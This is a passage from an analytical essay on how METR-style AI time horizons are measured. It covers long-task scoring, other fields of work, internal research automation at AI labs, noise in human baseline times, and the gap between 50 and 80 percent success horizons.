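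Earlier in the year, METR had seen signs of the same weakness in Mythos 5, which sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. For Mythos 5.1, METR used Sunlight, a task in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report, and *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*, a test of conceptual reasoning.

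Results like these are hard to convert into a time horizon. If no model produces a useful evaluation, every model's success rate is zero, and the data are compatible with any horizon well below the length of the task. No growth rate can be calculated until some models begin to succeed. The failures show only that current models have not reached the standard METR's staff applied, not that judgment is improving slowly.

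The mix of long tasks in a suite also affects the doubling time. Suppose a suite's short tasks are all software problems with automatic scoring, but half of its long tasks require judgment that models lack. Strong models will fail many of the long tasks for lack of judgment, which didn't affect weaker models' horizons, so growth will look slower. If all the long tasks were scored automatically too, the same models would have longer horizons and a shorter doubling time. Either suite could be reasonable, depending on whether the aim is to track software work or research as a whole, but a trend that switches from one to the other will partly reflect the change in tasks.

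### Beyond 30 hours

Even perfectly measured long tasks might not extend the old scale. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could change again beyond the range of TH1.1.

Suppose ability grows steadily, at a rate that has been doubling the horizon every 4.3 months. If each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours adds only half as much difficulty as before, the horizon will start to double every 2.2 months. If each adds twice as much as before, the doubling time will rise to 8.6 months. Either way, a chart of horizons would show a sudden change of pace in 2026, even though AI was still improving at the same rate.

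Tasks shared with TH1.1 can't reveal such a bend, because they all lie below it. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the checks people run on a straight-line model will miss it. On their own plot of estimated difficulty against human time, the long tasks would visibly depart from the line, but the plot could not show why. The curve would flatten in the same way whether the guessed times were too long or the tasks really were easier for AI than their length suggests. To distinguish the two, an analyst would need at least some long tasks that people have been timed completing.

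## Do other kinds of work show the same growth?

METR's suites consist almost entirely of software and research tasks, while the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing. In other fields, models' time horizons could be much shorter, grow more slowly, or both. If horizons in some field are 50 times shorter than in software but double every four months, as they do in software, that field is about two years behind. If they double every 20 months instead, the field falls further behind each year.

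### Horizons from published scores

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared several fields using nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new tests and chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take humans and find public scores for many leading models.

METR's usual method requires every model's result on every task, but developers often publish only one percentage for a whole benchmark. Where METR had scores for groups of tasks, such as the easy, medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench (a programming contest benchmark), it estimated both the horizon and the slope β. A single percentage is not enough to estimate both, so where that was all METR had, it set β to 0.6 per doubling of task length, roughly the average on TH1, and chose the horizon at which the success curve predicts the model's actual score. For multiple-choice questions,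 it also allowed for lucky guesses.

The fixed slope can distort estimates of growth as well as level. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 4-, 16- and 64-minute tasks. One model scores 70 percent, and another scores 90 percent a year later.

| Assumed slope | Horizon at 70 percent | Horizon at 90 percent | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53 minutes | 5.1 hours | 4.7 months |
| 1.2 | 39 minutes | 1.9 hours | 7.6 months |

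If the true slope is 1.2, assuming 0.6 makes growth look much too fast. On LiveCodeBench, the true slope is well above 0.6, so the shortcut exaggerated both the growth rate and the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. The shortcut worked better on METR's own tasks, where its horizons were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25 percent.

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | 50 percent horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
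|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, competition mathematics | TH1, LiveCodeBench, GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

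TH1's horizon was about 100 minutes and had been doubling every four months since 2024, which put it in the middle of the software and reasoning group. Horizons for computer use were far shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. OSWorld traced 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That may not explain the weak results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying code. Driving is the only field in the table with clearly slower growth.

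The doubling times for single benchmarks are rough, partly because many of the human times are guesses. For the AIME, a three-hour mathematics exam with 15 questions, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then divided each time by the chance that a strong contestant gets the question right, from 98 percent on the first to 10 percent on the last. This makes the last question about 49 times as long as the first, a range of 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3. The wider range shortened METR's doubling time for this benchmark to about three months, from roughly seven without the adjustment.

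The adjustment is defensible because a question that most people fail is harder than its length suggests. But METR ignores failed human attempts in its own suite, so the two doubling times measure slightly different things. On OSWorld, METR lengthened every task by 38 percent to allow for human failures, which raises the time horizons but doesn't change the doubling time.

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people may tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Benchmark tasks also usually take few resources to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on them. Computer use was the only field in the study with very short horizons, so we can't tell from the results whether fields that start far behind usually catch up.

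The levels in the table are out of date, since the leading software horizon had reached about 12 hours by February 2026. The gap between fields was still large in January 2026, when METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. The same model's horizon on TH1 was 60 to 80 times as long. We can't calculate a growth rate for coffee-making from a single estimate.

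### Tasks whose length predicts little

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are clearly harder for AI. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, each doubling of task length raises the odds of failure by only 28 percent. A model that passes half of the one-hour tasks would still pass 27 percent of the 16-hour tasks, compared with 8 percent at a slope of 0.6.

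Video questions fell below the cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, its success rate would drop below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This does not mean the model could do 16 hours of human work, because a question about a long video may take no more steps than one about a short video, and a person can skip through the recording to find the answer.

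METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and difficulty. It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, whose creators had marked the parts of each video needed for the answer. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the 95 percent interval included zero. Video length is therefore a poor substitute for human time. METR had no human times for these questions, so it could not test whether human time predicted difficulty better.

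Pay is also a poor guide to difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The success rate of o1 was not significantly correlated with price, although one would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and be harder for AI. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own software tasks. A main contributor to the time horizon paper wrote in January 2026 that the reason was still unknown. Prices may partly reflect urgency or a client's budget, which would make them a poor measure of job length. METR suggests reporting the share of the available money that a model earns, which requires no assumption about length.

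The relationship between human time and model success can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict the results of GPT-4 Turbo but not those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, so METR could not reliably measure their horizons.

### Answers without written reasoning

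Whether a model writes out its reasoning can matter as much as the kind of task. Leading models normally do so before answering, and their horizons are much shorter when they have to answer immediately. Safety researchers track how well models perform without written reasoning because they cannot monitor reasoning that a model does not write down.

In September 2026, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Think Fast, a suite of 37 benchmarks that includes puzzles, mathematics, programming and hidden messages. They estimated its 50 percent horizon without written reasoning at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. But Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few failures to determine where its success curve falls. The estimate depends heavily on how the researchers handled these near-perfect scores.

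| Data used, short-answer tasks only | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 31 actual benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| The same, plus 10 imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| The same, plus 3 imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |

(The 43 minutes is a median over resamplings, while the other two horizons are direct fits.)

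The researchers assumed that Astra would fail every task in the imaginary benchmarks. This is plausible for some kinds of task, since Astra solved only 15 percent of the KenKen number puzzles, which are much shorter. Astra might do better on other kinds of two-hour task, but no one has tested it on them. The upper limit of one hour therefore comes mostly from the assumption. When the researchers instead dropped the benchmarks on which Astra's performance barely varied, the estimate was about 9 minutes.

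Among the benchmarks that gave a usable result, Astra's horizons ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on detecting sabotage from an AI agent's actions. A combined horizon depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the suite contains.

The growth rate is even less certain. The estimate for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3 minutes, with an interval from under a minute to 62 minutes. That interval contains the whole range the researchers consider likely for Astra. Astra clearly improved on GPT-5.5, scoring 77 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, for example, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5. But results from this suite cannot reliably show how many doublings that improvement represents.

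### Research work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has begun to measure how often coding agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them, using a method described in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI agent classifies each task by how long a person would probably need and judges whether the coding agent succeeded. The September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 20 of 100 tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at half of the other 80, the reported success rate would be 50 percent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent.

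Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human direction, so a system could meet it without being able to complete the same tasks unaided.

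OpenAI's next report, on November 18, counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention and used an updated method. It gave these results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

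A rough calculation can convert these rates into time horizons. It treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws a success curve through each month's results. The 50 percent horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. TH1.1 gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023. By this calculation, horizons are much shorter on OpenAI's internal work than on METR's tasks but grow at a similar rate.

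Part of the growth may be spurious, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that both stronger models and better choices of task could explain the rise. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code to run finished models. If researchers had delegated only this kind of coding in March and had switched 39 percent of the tasks to monitoring by October, the overall success rate would have risen from 25 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents.

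That is an extreme example, but OpenAI did see a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. Delegation could also have hidden progress. If researchers came to trust agents with harder tasks of the same length, success rates would have risen less than the agents' ability. Tracking a fixed mix of tasks would help separate these effects.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

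### A 33-fold gap at 80 percent success

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam compares horizons at 80 percent success and estimates the benchmark horizons of recent models from their scores on the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one ability score. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizons from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

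The ratios in the essay imply 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The conversion gives the same models more than six hours. For the best model available on September 1, it gives 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts projected. Naam partly attributes the gap to benchmark designers preferring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

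Naam's essay addresses three objections: the ECI may be the wrong measure, some delegated tasks may be impossible, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies.

A gap appears even without the ECI, so the choice of the ECI cannot explain all of it. METR's tests gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a 50 percent horizon of about six hours. The calculation from OpenAI's internal results for March gives 51 minutes. The two estimates differ by a factor of about seven, which is large even though both are very uncertain.

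Impossible tasks are a more serious problem at an 80 percent success threshold than at 50 percent. A researcher may ask an agent to fix something it has no permission to change, or to implement an idea that cannot work. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80 percent of the time. The curve through OpenAI's two October results reaches 80 percent at 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. If a fifth of the tasks in both groups were impossible, the 80 percent horizon for the rest would be 44 minutes, and if two fifths were impossible, it would be about 2 hours 25 minutes. Even then, impossible tasks would explain only a ninefold gap.

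If Anthropic were ahead of other developers, that would not explain the 33-fold ratio either, because that ratio compares two estimates for the same models. It would matter for the 133-fold ratio and for conclusions about AI as a whole. Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It cannot be converted into a horizon or compared directly with OpenAI's success rates.

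METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

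A difference in how the two sides measure human time could account for much of the gap. METR measures how long skilled people take when they are new to a task. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If its estimates describe employees who know the code, they will be much shorter than METR's would be for the same work. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A correction of that size would raise Naam's 12 minutes to between 1 and 3.6 hours and reduce the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold, but the contractor-maintainer difference comes from too few issues to support a precise correction.

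A constant difference in human times would not explain slower growth. If each month has its own success curve, the two groups of tasks in OpenAI's report suggest slow growth at 80 percent. The 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, a doubling time of about 19 months. The 50 percent horizon grows much faster because October's curve is flatter, with a slope of 0.46 compared with 0.69 in March. If both curves had a slope of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon would rise from 8 to 31 minutes and double every 3.6 months.

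Both calculations use results on tasks that take two to eight hours to estimate success on tasks that take well under an hour. The difference between 3.6 and 19 months comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. To measure growth at 80 percent success directly, OpenAI would need to compare success rates on tasks that take about 5 to 60 minutes, with the same mix of work in both months.

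## What do errors in the human times do to the trend?

Errors in the human times change the doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. Such errors are likely in METR's suite because METR gets the human times for short and long tasks in different ways.

### Where the times come from

The human times for the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, came from METR staff. Those for the longer HCAST tasks came from paid professionals, most of whom attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. They earned a speed bonus only if they beat other participants. METR discarded attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Kwa and colleagues got 286 usable times from about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks.

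METR counts only successful attempts, partly because people often gave up for reasons that don't apply to AI. The other reason is cost, because using the failures properly would require many more attempts to measure how the success rate on each task rises with the time people spend on it.

Counting only successes makes long tasks look shorter than they are. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so people who needed longer are mostly missing from the data. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The table shows how large the effect could be if everyone worked until they finished or reached eight hours. It assumes that people's times vary as much as they appear to in METR's data, with 80 percent within about a factor of three of the typical time.

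| Typical time needed | Share of people who finish within 8 hours | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99 percent | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 81 percent | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50 percent | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19 percent | 5.2 hours |

Kwa and colleagues consider it possible that only unusually fast people finish long tasks, which would make a 16-hour task look only slightly longer than an 8-hour one. Strong models would then get too little credit for passing long tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

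METR has no successful baseline for most of its longest tasks, so a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an outside expert, using evidence such as how long quality-assurance testers took. The times are estimates for 12 percent of the tasks in TH1 and 29 percent in TH1.1.

Some of these estimates are clearly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that METR's data list at 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one. No baseliner ever completed it. The estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had to recruit and manage, and both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor is confident that both were honest but distrusts a system that rewards exaggeration.

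The times for long tasks may therefore be too short if people completed them and too long if METR had to estimate them. The contributor argues that this combination would make progress look too fast, because the estimated tasks tend to be the hardest. One of the paper's authors replied that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining and would have liked baselines for every task.

When the contributor removed the estimated tasks from the TH1 data, the trend hardly changed. METR may have corrected well for exaggeration, or the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no model passed them. If a model with a one-hour horizon fails a task, whether the task takes 10 hours or 18 makes little difference to the success curve.

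That second explanation no longer holds. Cotra reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The estimated times matter a lot for models this strong.

### How noisy are the times?

In March 2026, METR measured the random errors in its human times. For tasks that several people had completed, it compared each person's time with the geometric mean. For tasks with both an estimate and successful baselines, it compared the earlier estimate with the baselines. The errors were roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. The standard deviation in natural logarithms was 0.78 for a single baseline and 1.05 for an estimate.

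| Source of the human time | 80 percent of times fall within a factor of |
|---|---|
| One baseline | 2.7 |
| Two baselines | 2.0 |
| Four baselines | 1.6 |
| An estimate | 3.8 |

(METR rounds the first and last figures to three and four. The other two follow from dividing 0.78 by the square root of the number of baselines.)

By these figures, an estimate is about half as informative as a baseline. It may be less informative on the tasks that matter most, because METR could check estimates only on tasks that someone had completed. In an online discussion of METR's data, Alexander Barry recalls being told that only about 60 percent of estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three of the baseline times. If the errors are lognormal, 80 percent would fall within a factor of about five, rather than four.

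The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, so random errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose 40 tasks really take 8 hours, 20 take 16 hours and none take longer, and experts get half of the times right, double a quarter and halve the other quarter. They will list 20 tasks at 16 hours, 10 of which really take 8. They will also list 5 tasks at 32 hours, all of which really take 16. A model that is good at 8-hour tasks will then get credit for passing tasks listed at 16 hours.

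This mostly affects models whose horizons are near the upper end of the suite. At shorter lengths, the tasks with a given recorded time include both shorter tasks that were overestimated and longer ones that were underestimated, so the errors are more balanced.

### Estimating a horizon without the noise

No one can remove the noise from the recorded times, but it is easy to add more. A method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", uses the effect of extra noise to estimate what the result would be with none. METR applied it as follows:

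1. Multiply each task's human time by a random factor. The factors vary most for estimated tasks and least for tasks with many baselines. SWAA times stay as they are.
2. Fit the success curve to the altered data and read off the model's horizon. Do this for 200 altered copies of the data.
3. Repeat with different amounts of noise, written λ. At λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the noise already in the data.
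4. Fit the curve exp(gλ) to the ratio between the new horizons and the original one. The number g describes how quickly the horizon grows as noise is added.
5. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the added noise cancels the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original one divided by exp(g).

For Claude Opus 4.6, exp(g) was about 1.57, so adding as much noise as the data already contained lengthened the model's horizon by about 57 percent on average. Removing the existing noise would shorten the horizon by the same factor, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

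That figure is very uncertain. With the same amount of added noise, the middle 95 percent of the altered data sets gave anything from no change to a 150 percent increase. Dividing 12 hours by the corresponding factors, 1 and 2.5, gives a range of 4 hours 48 minutes to 12 hours. Overall, METR judges that correcting for noise could shorten the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but it can't rule out anything between 0 and 60 percent.

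METR also applied SIMEX to Opus 4.6 with other success curves. Before the correction, the standard curve gave a horizon of 12 hours, while a curve with one slope for all models gave a little over 8 hours. After the correction, all four curves that produced a result gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Noise in the human times may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the curves.

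SIMEX assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to make the human times too high or too low. If testers routinely exaggerated their hours, the method would not detect it.

In a second, simpler test, METR set the human time of every task longer than 8 hours to exactly 8 hours. This shortened recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15 percent. Some models still had horizons above 8 hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks can't be the main reason for the high figures. But the test doesn't correct other errors, such as a two-hour task that METR listed at six hours.

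### From mistimed tasks to a wrong doubling time

If METR records a task's true time t as c × t^k, the recorded doubling time is the true one divided by k. Suppose METR timed one-minute tasks correctly, but tasks listed at 16 hours really take 8, with the error growing evenly on a logarithmic scale in between. In minutes, c is 1 and 960 = 480^k, so

k = log 960 / log 480 ≈ 1.11

A recorded doubling time of 4.0 months would actually be about 4.4 months. A task listed at one hour would take about 40 minutes, and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would be a little over 6 hours. That reduction of almost half is larger than METR's rough 30 percent but still within METR's range.

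The same twofold error affects a trend more if the trend covers fewer doublings. In each row of the next table, the human times are correct at the start of the trend and twice as long as they should be at 16 hours.

| Horizon at the start | Recorded doublings up to 16 hours | True doublings | True doubling time if the chart shows 4.0 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 14.8 | 13.8 | 4.3 months |
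| 1 minute | 9.9 | 8.9 | 4.4 months |
| 4 minutes | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 months |
| 1 hour | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 months |

A trend that starts with GPT-2 begins at two seconds, while one that starts with GPT-4 begins at about four minutes. METR timed people on most of its shorter tasks but estimated the times for most of the longest ones, so much of the error probably lies at the long end. In that case, the GPT-4 trend includes nearly all of it. If the error instead built up evenly from the one-minute tasks onward, the GPT-4 trend would exclude part of it, and k would still be 1.11.

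SIMEX suggests a similar pattern. METR found that noise had no substantial effect on 50 percent horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower the end of the trend but not the beginning. From GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 30 percent shorter, the doubling time would be 5.0 months, and if it were 60 percent shorter, 5.7 months. A line fitted to all the models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would usually change less, because most of their horizons would stay the same.

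### The November 2026 reanalysis

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 29, 2026, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. The reanalysis allowed for three things that METR's published intervals leave out: failed attempts, the small number of people who completed each task, and the guesswork on tasks that no one completed.

Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for models' horizons by only 14 percent. A single task's time can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but independent errors partly average out over many tasks. The choice of tasks also already makes the intervals so wide that the uncertainty in the human times adds little to them.

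Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An increase makes sense, since a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. The effect on the doubling time depends on how much the increase differs between models. Even if GPT-4's horizon rose by 28 percent and Opus 4.6's by 47 percent, the gap between them would grow by only 0.2 doublings, and the doubling time would fall from 4.7 to about 4.5 months.

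By METR's figures, people one standard deviation slower than average take about 2.2 times as long. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is roughly the change we would see if all the baseliners were one standard deviation slower or faster than the people they represent. Kwa and colleagues expect errors in both directions, because their baseliners knew less about each project than a regular employee would but were probably more skilled than the average software engineer.

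Failed attempts matter far more if the aim is to compare AI directly with the baseliners. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a different horizon, the length of the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period.

The faster growth could come largely from the geometry of the two success curves. The new horizon is the point where the model's curve crosses the baseliners' curve. If the two slopes stay constant, the crossing point grows faster than the model's ordinary horizon by a factor of

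β(model) / (β(model) − β(people))

With a slope of 0.6 for models and 0.43 for people, the factor is about 3.5, which shortens the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. If the slope for people were 0.35, the doubling time would be 2.8 months, and if it were 0.5, it would be 1.1 months. The result therefore depends heavily on how often people fail long tasks.

METR's records are a poor guide to how steeply people's success rates fall as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the baseliners' own 50 percent horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They think this figure is artificially low because the baseliners had incentives to give up early. If people had better incentives to persist, their success rates would probably fall less steeply, and the new horizon would grow more slowly.

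### Stronger baseliners on harder tasks

The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for is plausible, because METR tries to match people with suitable tasks. Suppose typical engineers did the 4-minute tasks, but the people who did the 8-hour tasks were twice as fast. A typical engineer would need 16 hours for those tasks. The gap between the short and long tasks would then be 7.9 doublings instead of the recorded 6.9, and a recorded doubling time of 4.0 months would really be 3.5.

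Even if METR had assigned tasks at random, counting only successes would have a similar effect, because the people who complete the hardest tasks are likely to be the strongest.

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the baseliners they trusted most, then with the best time on each task, and then with the worst. Their results were largely robust, but these checks can't rule out the bias, because if only strong people attempted a hard task, even the worst time on it comes from a strong person.

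Testing for the bias would require records of which person did which task. An analyst could then estimate each baseliner's speed and each task's length together, much as IRT estimates ability and difficulty. Results from people who had completed both short and long tasks would allow all the times to be placed on a common scale. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed for this.

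## Does the trend differ at 50 and 80 percent success?

Many users need better odds of success than 50 percent, so METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which are several times shorter. The two horizons double at the same rate if success curves are equally steep for newer and older models. If the curves are flatter for newer models, 80 percent horizons grow more slowly than 50 percent horizons.

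### From one threshold to the other

Both horizons come from the same fitted curve. At 80 percent success the odds of passing are 4 to 1, so β(log h − log t) in the formula for the success curve must equal the natural logarithm of 4. Solving for the task length t gives

h80 = h50 × (1/4)^(1/β)

For another success rate p, the 1/4 becomes 1/p − 1, which is 1/9 at 90 percent and 1/99 at 99 percent.

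This formula needs a slope β per unit of natural logarithm, the unit METR uses. Nguyen and Fithian use base-2 logarithms, so their β is the change per doubling of task length. Dividing a slope per doubling by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to METR's unit. A slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.87, which makes h80 about a fifth of h50. Using 0.6 without converting it would wrongly give a tenth.

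When the slope is measured per doubling of task length, the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, in doublings, is 1.39 divided by the slope. At a slope of 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings. If every model has that slope, the 80 percent line on the log plot is parallel to the 50 percent line and 2.3 doublings below it, so the two horizons have the same doubling time.

Suppose instead that the slope drifts from 0.60 to 0.42 over 24 months.

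| | Start | 24 months later | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 10 minutes | 10 hours 40 minutes | 6 | 4.0 months |
| 80 percent horizon | 2 minutes | 64 minutes | 5 | 4.8 months |
| Ratio | 5 | 10 | | |

The widening gap leaves five doublings at 80 percent success instead of six. Like errors in the human times, this drift matters less in a longer record. Over twelve doublings, the same widening would lengthen the 80 percent doubling time by only 9 percent.

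### Has the gap widened?

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 213 days at 80 percent success and 212 days at 50 percent. The uncertainty was about 40 days either way, so the two were indistinguishable. METR calls the trends very similar and expects the same at higher success rates.

METR's January 2026 update gave doubling times for TH1.1 only at 50 percent success. The horizons of individual models since early 2025 suggest that the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons has grown.

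| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 0.70 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 min | 32 min | 5.4 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.41 |
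| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 min | 70 min | 10.3 | 0.41 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from TH1.1 and the others from TH1. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares METR's results for GPT-5 and o3.

Taken at face value, the two horizons grew at very different rates between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The 50 percent horizon doubled 3.6 times in a year, or every 3.3 months, while the 80 percent horizon doubled 2.2 times, or every 5.4 months. A correction METR made in March 2026 can't explain the widening gap between the two horizons. It fixed a mistake that had made every curve slightly too flat, and only the Opus 4.6 figures include it. Correcting the other rows would lower their ratios and make the widening larger.

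But a single model's ratio is very uncertain. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 came out in the same month, and one model's ratio is twice the other's. Opus 4.5's ratio fell to about 8 on TH1.1, based on an 80 percent horizon of 42 minutes that Thomas Kwa of METR gave in an online discussion. Model J, the invented model with 100 unrelated tasks, has a fitted slope of 0.62 and a ratio of 4.7. The standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 13 for that ratio, which includes the ratio in every row of the table.

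Errors in the human times also widen the gap between the two horizons, because they flatten the success curve. METR's SIMEX correction for these errors shortened Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon and lengthened its 80 percent horizon by 9 percent, which reduced the ratio between them from 10 to 6. METR also attributes part of the curve's flatness to occasional failures on very easy tasks.

A shared slope also predicts unseen results better than separate slopes do, which is evidence against drift. When METR pulled the models' slopes toward a common value, the predictions kept improving until all the slopes were the same. In Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, separate slopes predicted better on only one measure, which was at the 50 percent level. With a shared slope, METR's figures imply horizons for Opus 4.6 of a little over 8 hours at 50 percent and about 1 hour 35 minutes at 80 percent. That is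 a fivefold gap, and the shared slope makes the doubling times at the two thresholds equal by construction.

These comparisons show that estimating a separate slope for each AI model adds more noise than information, but not that the slope has stayed constant. A statistical model with one extra parameter that lets the slope change gradually with release date might predict better than either version, but neither METR nor Nguyen and Fithian tried one. Slower growth at 80 percent therefore remains possible, but METR's data don't establish it.

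### An average task or a random one

An 80 percent horizon has two reasonable definitions, which can give very different values. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss calls them typical and marginal. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model would have an 80 percent chance of passing a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it would have an 80 percent chance of passing a randomly chosen task.

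Suppose a model passes a ten-minute task of average difficulty 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that a third of ten-minute tasks are 3 logits harder than average and a third are 3 logits easier. The model passes 99 percent of the easy tasks and 17 percent of the hard ones, so its overall pass rate is 65 percent. The easy tasks raise the rate by less than the hard tasks lower it, because 80 percent is already close to the maximum. The model therefore averages 80 percent only on tasks shorter than ten minutes. At 50 percent, the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the two definitions agree.

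For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80 percent figures are about ten times too long, since users care about random tasks.

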